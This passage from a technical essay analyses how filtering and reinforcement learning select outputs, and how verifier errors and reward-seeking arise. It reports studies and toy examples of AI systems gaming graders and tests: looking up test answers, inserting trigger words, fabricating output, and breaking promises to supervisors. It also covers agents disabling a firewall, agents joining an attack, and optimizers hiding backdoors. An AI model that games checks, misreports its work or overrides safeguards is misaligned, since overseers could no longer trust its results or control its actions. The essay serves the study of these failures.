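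The 1/p limit also applies to training if the task is writing text and the imitation is exact. Training multiplies each token's probability by the chance of passing after that token divided by the chance before it. When these ratios are multiplied along the text, the intermediate chances cancel, so a text that passes becomes 1/p times as likely.

The cancellation fails when the environment adds its own chance events, as when an agent works with servers, websites or people. Successful runs then include good luck as well as good decisions, and Russo points out that a model can imitate only the decisions.

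Suppose an agent has to install an update. The server responds nine times in ten, and the agent then succeeds. When the server doesn't respond, the agent reports the problem 99% of the time, which fails the check. The other 1% of the time, it switches off the firewall and forces the installation through, which passes the check. The pass rate is 90.1%, and the agent switches off the firewall in one run in 1,000.

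Filtering hardly changes this. Among successful runs, the agent switches off the firewall in about 1.1 per 1,000, because the server responded in nearly all of them. But an agent that exactly imitates successes can't control whether the server works. When the server fails, the only successful examples are those in which the agent switched off the firewall, so the imitating agent switches it off every time the server fails, which is one run in ten. The dangerous action becomes 100 times more likely, even though 1/p is only 1.11.

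The success rate rises from 90.1% to 100%, consistent with Russo's guarantee that exact imitation never lowers it. The trust region allows the change because it weights each situation by how often successful runs reach it, and few successful runs include a failed server. A real model might not learn the habit from one example in 1,000 successful runs, but in reinforcement learning every success in that situation makes the next one more likely.

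### Selection across many tasks

A filter's selection on one task has no effect on the next, whereas training carries changes forward. If a trait raises the chance of passing on many tasks, each of them can reinforce it, even if the trait helps only slightly on any one task.

Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a model tries to work out what the tests check instead of what the customer wants. These test-focused attempts pass 60% of the time, while ordinary attempts pass 50%. Filtering raises the share of test-focused attempts from 1% to 1.2%, and every new task starts again from 1%. If training exactly imitated the successes on each task and carried the result over to the next, the odds of a test-focused attempt would grow by a factor of 1.2 with each task. The share of such attempts would reach 6% after ten tasks, 49% after 25 and 99% after 50.

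Each round has a limit of about 2, but the limits multiply, as they do for a series of different checks, so the combined limit after 25 rounds is in the tens of millions. Running the same reliable check twice adds no selection, but training on 25 different tasks can reward the same habit 25 times.

Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. For a check, it gives the change in a trait's average after one round of exact selection:

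$$\text{change in trait}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{passing},\,\text{trait})}{p}.$$

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success, as long as it appears more often among attempts that pass. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple model trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the model's possible actions displayed the trait, its level could not change.

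Trying to please the grader (the process that assigns rewards) could help a model on almost every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when this reward-seeking should spread. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to spread. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced about ten times, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced all 1,000 times. In the toy model, reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting probability if training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

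Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this trait in a real training run. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so a check passes both. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, which made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and then measured how differently the copies behaved.

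They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
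|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents discussed honesty, which may have made the models more honest overall, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. That difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Other tests used harmless preferences, such as whether the grader liked double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Results changed comparatively little across versions when the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, so the growing response to the grader wasn't just a greater readiness to believe such documents.

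Explicit training in cheating had a similar effect. The researchers tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to exploit flaws in tests. Their behavior shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards what they believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the main effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. A different model or a smaller amount of reinforcement learning could explain the disagreement. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with the scale of training and with a model's awareness of its situation. For now, though, the evidence that it increases during an ordinary training run comes from a single run.

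*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the trait afterwards. A developer can calculate a filter's limit using only p, the pass rate on one task, but predicting what training will select also requires knowing which traits make passing more likely across the whole set of tasks.

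## When the check makes mistakes

The limit of 1/p applies to any check, even one that passes only wrong outputs. The quality of the accepted outputs depends on two kinds of error. A **false pass**, or false positive, is a wrong output that passes the check. A **false failure**, or false negative, is a correct output that fails it.

### The share of passing outputs that are correct

Let c be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that pass, and f the share of wrong outputs that pass. Correct passes then make up tc of the base distribution and false passes make up f(1 − c), so

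$$p=tc+f(1-c),\qquad \text{correct share of passes}=\frac{tc}{tc+f(1-c)}.$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, where t is the share of correct outputs that pass the check and f is the share of wrong outputs that pass. A check that passes every correct output and 1% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 100. Whether that is enough depends on the odds before filtering.

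| Correct before filtering | Pass probability, p | Correct among passes | KL, this check (nats) | KL, faultless check (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 99% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1.99% | 50% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 1% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001% | 1.00% | 0.01% | 4.6 | 13.8 |

False passes keep p at or above 1% here, however hard the task is. The divergence therefore never exceeds about 4.6 nats, a modest figure, even when nearly every accepted output is wrong. The waiting time is misleading in the same way. If one draft in 10,000 is correct, a faultless check would need about 10,000 drafts before one passed, but this check needs about 100. An unexpectedly quick success on a very hard task is a reason to suspect the check. For 99% of passes in this example to be correct, the check could pass only about one in a million wrong drafts.

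If the company can keep drawing outputs and no wrong output ever passes, false failures only lengthen the wait, unless they exclude some kind of correct output altogether. They do more damage when attempts are limited. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzes a software agent whose repairs to real programs were checked by a language model. With one attempt per problem, the check lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

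### Why more drafts don't help

Further sampling can't raise the correct share of passes on a given task, because the filtered distribution is already what an unlimited search produces. If the company draws up to n drafts and takes the first that passes, its chance of ending up with a correct one is

$$\frac{tc}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^n\right).$$

Iyengar proves this formula for a random choice among the passing drafts, which gives the same result. On the task where 1% of drafts are correct, a batch of 100 includes a correct one 63% of the time, but the company chooses a correct one only 44% of the time. With 1,000 drafts, the batch almost certainly includes a correct draft, but the company's chance of choosing one levels off at 50%.

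*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to decide which passing programs were correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models match it. One incorrect program that passed was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

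They also found that programs accepted after many attempts were worse than those accepted early, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks produce a correct pass within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Within a single task, each draw is still independent of the ones before, so the result doesn't contradict the formula.

Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy, with 50% of drafts correct, and half are very hard, with 0.01% correct. The check again passes all correct drafts and 1% of wrong ones. If the company draws one draft per task, 97% of the passing drafts are correct, because nearly all of them come from easy tasks. If it keeps drawing until every task has a pass, only 50% are correct. If a wrong draft that passes loses the company four times what a correct draft gains, the best limit is four drafts per task, and a limit of 28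 or more is worse than not attempting the tasks. When Stroebl and colleagues applied the same ratio of loss to gain to real samples from four models, the best limit for each model was five attempts or fewer, even with free computing.

Iyengar repeated the comparison between models but measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, f rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. With these values of f, if 10% of the weaker model's programs and 90% of the stronger model's were correct, and all correct programs passed, about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the stronger model's.

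### Stricter marks and extra judges

The company can raise the correct share without changing the generator only by raising t/f. If the check is a pass mark on a score, a higher mark may raise this ratio, but it lowers t as well as f. Suppose a mark of 80 passes 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, so t/f is 9. A mark of 95 might pass 30% of correct drafts and 1% of wrong ones, which raises the ratio to 30. But if that same 1% of wrong drafts also scores above 99, while only 2% of correct drafts do, a mark of 99 cuts the ratio to 2.

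Dorner, Chen and colleagues prove in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) that results with very strict pass marks generally can't be predicted from results with lenient ones. How much the first small increases in the mark help depends on how well the score separates the worst drafts, while the eventual limit on accuracy depends on how well it separates the best. In one of their tests, on a school mathematics question, best-of-n gave nearly the same accuracy with different scoring models up to three draws, then the results diverged.

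They also find that if a higher score always means an equal or higher chance of being correct, taking the first draft above a suitable pass mark is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of drafts. As the number of drafts grows, this advantage disappears and both methods reach the same accuracy ceiling. So when outputs are simply right or wrong, using a graded score does not avoid the verifier's errors among its highest scores. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this work by considering how well the generator covers good answers, as well as the verifier's errors.

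Another way to make a check stricter is to take a majority vote of several judges. This helps if their mistakes differ, but judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio t/f fell slightly. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 drafts per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points.

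### When training rewards false passes

A filter leaves correct passes and false passes in their original proportions. Training on the same verdicts can raise or lower the share of passes that are correct, depending largely on whether the errors are random.

Suppose that in the task where one output in 10,000 is correct, the check has a 1% chance of passing a wrong output, independently each time. If a model exactly imitates the outputs that pass, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by about 100, so the correct share rises to 1% after one round, 50% after two and 99% after three. Now suppose instead that the same 1% of wrong outputs pass every time. The first round again raises the correct share to 1%, but after that every output the model produces passes, so the reward no longer favors the correct ones.

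Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. In their model of random errors, the average reward for an output is

$$f+(t-f)\,r,$$

where r is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant f. The strength of the training signal is then proportional to t − f, which statisticians call the **Youden index**. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.) Theory predicts that a model improves if the index is positive, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Filtering depends on the ratio t/f, so a check can be excellent for training and poor for filtering. The check in the table has an index of 0.99, yet on the task where one output in 10,000 is correct, 99% of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

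Experiments partly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions (an index of 0.2), compared with 75.9% without reward errors. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed time or includes a KL penalty.

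*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added random and systematic errors to a faultless check on sums of decimals. Two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90% when trained with the faultless check. Random errors and systematic false failures mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, where the check was set to reject every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

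False passes did more damage. When the check accepted answers close to the correct one, by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off below what it could have reached. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

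The initial error rate did not determine either result. Training went worse when the check accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided check produced fewer false passes at the start. This was probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. When three-word phrases served as passwords, the outcome depended on how common a phrase was at first and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that accompanied bad answers led to collapse, while rare ones disappeared.

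### How false passes can crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when false passes take over. They assume that the check makes no false failures and that training follows the exact average gradient of the pass rate. Let w be the share of passing outputs that are wrong. For correct passes, false passes and failures respectively, let g_C, g_W and g_F be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's probability. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that group more common. The log odds of a pass being wrong, log(w/(1 − w)), then change at the rate

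$$p(1-p)\left[(g_W-g_C)\cdot(g_C-g_F)+w\,\lVert g_W-g_C\rVert^2\right].$$

The term containing w is never negative. False passes earn reward, so they influence each update, and their influence grows with their share. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when changes that favor correct outputs over failures also favor false passes over correct outputs, as might happen if learning the required answer format made it easier to copy a wrong answer. It is negative when those changes favor correct outputs over false passes, and it can then outweigh the term containing w.

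In their simplest example, a model has one correct output, one false pass and one failure, with a separate parameter for each. Training makes the more common passing output more likely relative to the other, just as one correct solution can crowd out another. Suppose the correct output starts at 10%, the false pass at 20% and the failure at 70%. Filtering would return the correct output a third of the time. Under training, the correct output's probability rises to about 15% when the pass rate reaches 90%, but falls to 6.5% at a pass rate of 99% and keeps falling. If the correct output had started more common than the false pass, the false pass would have disappeared instead.

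The rising pass rate hides this decline. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including every output, verdict and gradient, would be the same if all the passing outputs were correct. A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't tell whether they are all correct, but one with separate knowledge of the task may be able to. A rule that uses only the model and the check to limit how far the model moves can't guarantee fewer false passes without also losing correct outputs.

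The researchers tested the theory with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The check covered only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that failed, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test problems, 99.4% of its answers passed the check and 2.2% were correct.

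Auditing the passing answers to find out which were really correct reversed this result. The method uses the audits to estimate which change to the model would most reduce the known false passes. It then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate and adds the rest to the ordinary update. If the pass rate keeps rising as before, any probability taken from false passes must go to correct answers. The share of test answers that were correct was 97.2% when every passing answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

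This was a favorable test, since the audits were always right and the false passes came from a single trick. Egashira and colleagues also replaced their faulty check with the faultless one at some steps. Using it once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the password and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

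### Proof checkers, unit tests and model judges

How much auditing a check needs depends partly on where its errors come from. The table compares three common kinds.

| Check | What it examines | Source of false passes | Source of false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | The statement doesn't match the intended problem | The statement is unprovable as written, or the check runs out of time |
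| Unit tests | What a program does on chosen inputs | The program goes wrong on inputs nobody tested | A test demands something the task doesn't require |
| Model judge | Whether an output looks correct to another model | Wording or symbols that trigger approval | A correct answer in an unfamiliar form |

Proof checkers come closest to having no false passes, so Stroebl and colleagues treat them as faultless. But even a faultless checker certifies only that an output meets the specification it was given. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings in five collections of formal mathematics problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In one system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

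Unit tests have a similar and often wider gap between the specification and the task. The leaky date function passes all 40 tests, so it is a false pass only by the company's unstated standard. Gupta and Joshi studied a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. They report that an attacker making repeated attempts found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of cases. Adding tests can cause the opposite error. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

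Model judges can pass outputs that don't resemble an answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" passed 80.6% of the time on average with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, and 14.6% with GPT-4o. Training against one susceptible judge led a model to output "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. A model can easily produce these openings by chance, and each reward then makes them more common.

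The kind of check doesn't determine which error is more common, though. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because they don't recognize 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. But one such program also accepted whole numbers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Model judges usually accept too many wrong answers, but one reward model passed only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which error is more common depends on what a check examines and who built it.

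A check's error rate also depends on which model generated the outputs, so a company that changes its model has to measure the rate again. One judge that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The generator changes with every training update, and Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. This approach still relies on the model not deliberately writing outputs to get past the check.

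## When the task is very hard or the generator cannot be trusted

The limit of 1/p holds for any generator and any check, but it makes people safer only if the pass probability isn't tiny, the generator's ordinary outputs are safe, the generator isn't searching for ways to pass, and its outputs have no effects before the check. All four conditions hold for the date function when an ordinary model writes it and the tests run on an isolated machine, but possibly none hold when capable agents work on hard tasks.

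### When almost nothing passes

The table shows how the limit weakens as a task gets harder. The last column gives the highest base rate of catastrophe at which the limit alone keeps the chance of catastrophe after filtering to at most 1 in 1,000.

| Pass probability, p | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Largest density ratio | Highest tolerable base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
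| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 19.9 | 1 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 29.9 | 1 billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 39.9 | 1 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

As the pass rate p falls from 0.01 to 10⁻¹², the KL divergence grows sixfold, while the largest density ratio grows by a factor of ten billion. When p is low enough, a generator's clean record also stops limiting how often disasters can occur among the outputs that pass. A company that has used a million outputs without a disaster can be about 95% confident that the generator produces at most three disasters per million outputs. If p is 0.01, filtering can then raise that rate to at most 3 in 10,000. If p is one in a million, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 3, which is useless because a probability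 can't exceed 1.

A very small p removes the guarantee but doesn't by itself make harm likely. Harm becomes more likely only if harmful outputs pass more often than harmless ones, and on some hard tasks the two pass at similar rates.

Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, shows both possibilities with a game. An agent has to place N Lego bricks in a row near a human operator. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing, which fails the task. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it instead presses a button that kills the operator and places a normal brick. Kwa models training for capability as conditioning on success, which is what a filter does.

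If wobbly bricks count, killing the operator hardly helps. A run of 75 bricks succeeds only about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, but the probability that a successful run includes a killing is still only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, twice that of an ordinary run.

In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if the agent has placed a wobbly brick while the operator is alive. A harmless run therefore needs a normal brick at every step, which has a probability of 1/4 each time. If the agent kills the operator early, either kind of brick works from then on, which doubles the chance of success at each remaining step to about 1/2. With 65 or more bricks, most successful runs include a killing. With 75, more than 99% do, and the probability of passing is about 10⁻⁴².

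A company that literally filtered towers would never get one that passes, because nobody could draw 10⁴² of them. The danger comes from faster methods that approach the same distribution, such as training on short towers and then on longer ones. Kwa calls the assumptions unrealistic and finds the result more interesting than directly concerning.

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes a much broader claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He considers a plan drawn at random from all those anyone could write down, with the odds depending on length, and known only to achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a human brain as fast software. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because success would usually require dangerous capabilities and plans work more often if they also seize resources and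 remove threats.

A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* didn't see why most successful plans would be lethal, and guessed that the reasoning might be that lethal plans have more workable variants. They do in Kwa's example of the clumsy operator, because each step after the killing has two acceptable bricks instead of one. Quintin Pope objected that any process that generates plans can be described as random sampling from some distribution. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify the distribution and how it differs from the one behind human plans. Another commenter answered that artificial networks lack many features of human biology and culture, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ from each other.

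### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines the Outcome Pump, a filter that uses the whole world as its generator. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin lands heads. If the outcome is too improbable, the machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

The pump also has a graded mode, in which the chance of a reset depends on the outcome. In the story, a man in a wheelchair uses this mode when his mother is trapped in a burning building. He makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. When the owner tries again and rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.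 (His subject is how much information human values contain, and the pump is not an AI.)

A pass/fail wish can go wrong in the same way, but the risk depends on p. Suppose rescuers would get the mother out within 20 minutes 30% of the time, and an explosion would throw her out once in 100,000 times. If the owner asks only that she be outside in 20 minutes, he nearly always gets a rescue, and the explosion's probability rises to only about 1 in 30,000. If he asks that she be 100 meters away in five seconds, no rescuer can manage it, so almost every future that passes contains an explosion or something equally violent, even if such futures were very rare before the wish.

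The graded mode can also be mild, depending on the range of reset probabilities, which the story doesn't give. If the reset probability never goes above 99%, the pump can shift the odds between any two outcomes by at most a factor of 100, which isn't enough to make a very rare explosion more likely than an ordinary rescue.

This defense of modest wishes assumes that rescue was fairly likely. The pump draws from the futures that physics allows, which may differ from the ones people expect. If the next few minutes were almost completely determined and no rescuer was coming, every future with the mother outside might depend on some bizarre accident. A false reading from the pump's own sensors might then be more likely than such an accident.

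Yudkowsky's pump has an Emergency Regret Button as a safety device. If the owner presses it, the pump almost always resets that future. In the story, a burning beam kills the owner as he reaches for the button. A future passes this check if the owner doesn't press the button, whether because he is content or because he is dead.

### What a few bits can select

According to one argument, quantilizers offer little beyond a limit on the length of an AI's output, because a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q does about as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 bits.

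The proof works in both directions, up to a fixed number of extra bits. If a strategy with an n-bit description has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, the best 20-bit strategy has a probability of about one in a million, so everything in the top millionth is at least as good. Conversely, in a long numbered series of random draws from the base distribution, about one draw in a million belongs to the top millionth, so the first of these probably has a number no higher than a few million. An optimizer with slightly more than 20 bits can specify that draw by its number.

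Short strings can specify powerful programs, so a strategy might be to type a few lines of code into a computer and let the program carry out the rest of the task. On this view, doubts about whether restricting an AI's output makes it safe therefore apply equally to quantilizers. The second half of the proof also applies to filters, since an optimizer with slightly more than log₂(1/p) bits could specify the first draft that passes.

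The reply is that a quantilizer's usefulness and safety depend on its base distribution. If a robot has to make coffee and the base distribution is random motor commands, nearly every draw leaves it twitching on the floor. Getting any coffee would take an astronomically small q, and at that q the limit on selection would protect nobody. But if people steering the robot by joystick make coffee half the time, and a model learns to imitate them, a quantilizer with q = 25% picks from the best quarter of human attempts. In the terms of the argument, this is a superintelligence that can output two bits, which it can use only to choose among about four human attempts.

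The equivalence still holds after this reply, but it is much less worrying, because the "fixed number of extra bits" depends on the base distribution. A dangerous program may be short in a programming language even though people would type it less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. The limit then protects well against that program, but only if the generator behaves like those people.

### Language models that imitate people

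Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) doubts that language models can supply a base distribution of this kind. The natural approach is to train a model on human writing and ask it how a good person would carry out the task. One sample gives roughly what a person would propose, which is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If we take the best of many samples, the model may be imitating a rarer kind of author, which might be a biologist more capable than any alive or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that selecting among samples makes such a model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful.

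How much this matters depends on how hard the task is. Suppose one sample in a million imitates a deceptive AI, and these samples pass half the time. The table shows how the deceptive share of passing samples changes as the task gets harder for ordinary samples.

| Pass rate of ordinary samples | Pass probability, p | Deceptive share of passing samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
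| 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 33% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 in a million | 99.8% |

A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing, not safer than the model they draw from, and that they suit tasks that need little filtering. The commenter also thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than the possibility that the training data was unsafe.

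Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study the gap between an imitator and the people it imitates in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Training keeps the people's KL divergence from the model small, but the model's divergence from the people can still be infinite. If the people never wipe the backups and the model gives wiping a probability of 0.5%, the people diverge from the model by only 0.005 nats. With p = 0.01, filtering could raise that 0.5% to 50%. The filtered model would then do something the people never do, while staying within the filter's limit relative to the original model.

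Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis that predicts people well, there is another that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event, then predicts whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A policy can therefore behave like people until the event and then pursue the reward, with a total divergence of about Δ bits.

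The extra instructions have to compute the reward and recognize the event, and both tasks can be simple. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A filter is less exposed to this problem than an arbitrary policy with a KL budget. If Δ is 30, the switch to pursuing reward has a weight of about one in a billion. A policy with a budget of 30 bits can switch every time, while a filter with p = 0.01 raises the weight to at most one in ten million.

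Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base model from which the agent could diverge by 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the agent used single spacing to fit more of these empty replies into the transcript. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript is full of silence, the base model predicts more of it.

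With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing only some of the time. A 10-nat filter makes an output about 22,000 times more likely. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just apologized for being a bother. So the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from real conversations while staying within 10 nats of the base model. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

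The experiment confirms that training can amplify simple behavior that people don't show, but not the theorem's premise that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator that keeps every plausible hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns, and uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. If a filter drew from this imitator and counted requests for help as failures, no output would be more than 1/p times as likely as it was among the people, where p is the probability that a draw passes. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator,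 and p could be very small if it often asked for help.

### Generators that look for ways to pass

A high pass probability doesn't make the accepted drafts trustworthy if the generator has learned to pass without doing the task. For example, an agent might read the 40 tests for the date function before writing any code, and then pass 99% of the time. Keeping only the drafts that pass shifts their distribution by just 0.01 nats and makes no draft more than about 1.01 times as likely as before. If 30% of the drafts just look up the 40 expected answers, about 30% of the accepted ones do too.

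The optimization happened inside the generator, so the base distribution already reflects it. The new agent looks up answers in 30% of its drafts, 3,000 times as often as an older model, which did so in one draft out of 10,000.

Pass/fail checks can discourage this kind of gaming. For example, teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores may teach to the test, which raises scores but leaves students knowing less. If every extra point earns money, strong and weak teachers have the same incentive to do this. A fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark changes that incentive. In the table, strong teachers average 75 points when they teach honestly and weak teachers average 55. Scores have a standard deviation of 10, and teaching to the test adds 10 points.

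| Pass mark | Strong, honest | Strong, teaching to the test | Weak, honest | Weak, teaching to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93% | 99% | 31% | 69% |
| 80 | 31% | 69% | 1% | 7% |

With a pass mark of 60, strong teachers gain only 6 percentage points by teaching to the test, while weak teachers gain 38. Strong teachers who care about their students may not bother. With a pass mark of 80, strong teachers can gain as much as weak ones could at 60, and weak teachers would have to cheat outright to have much chance of passing.

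The protection comes from teachers caring about something besides the bonus. A generator whose only goal is to pass would game the test for any gain, however small. The example also assumes that the teachers know the rule. A school that looks at old results and picks at random among the teachers who reached the mark is filtering a fixed distribution. Once teachers respond to the mark, the distribution changes, and 1/p doesn't limit how much.

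AI agents have behaved like the weak teachers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that agents on hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Agents may also try to learn how graders score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this was the most common reason OpenAI's agents gave for joining an attack on the company Hugging Face.

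A generator with its own purpose could also exploit its freedom to choose among passing outputs. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) considers an optimizer that is very good at finding passing outputs but may choose among them for a hidden reason. If one passing program in a billion contains a backdoor, the optimizer might return that program every time. Everything it returns passes, so p is 1 and the filter has no effect.

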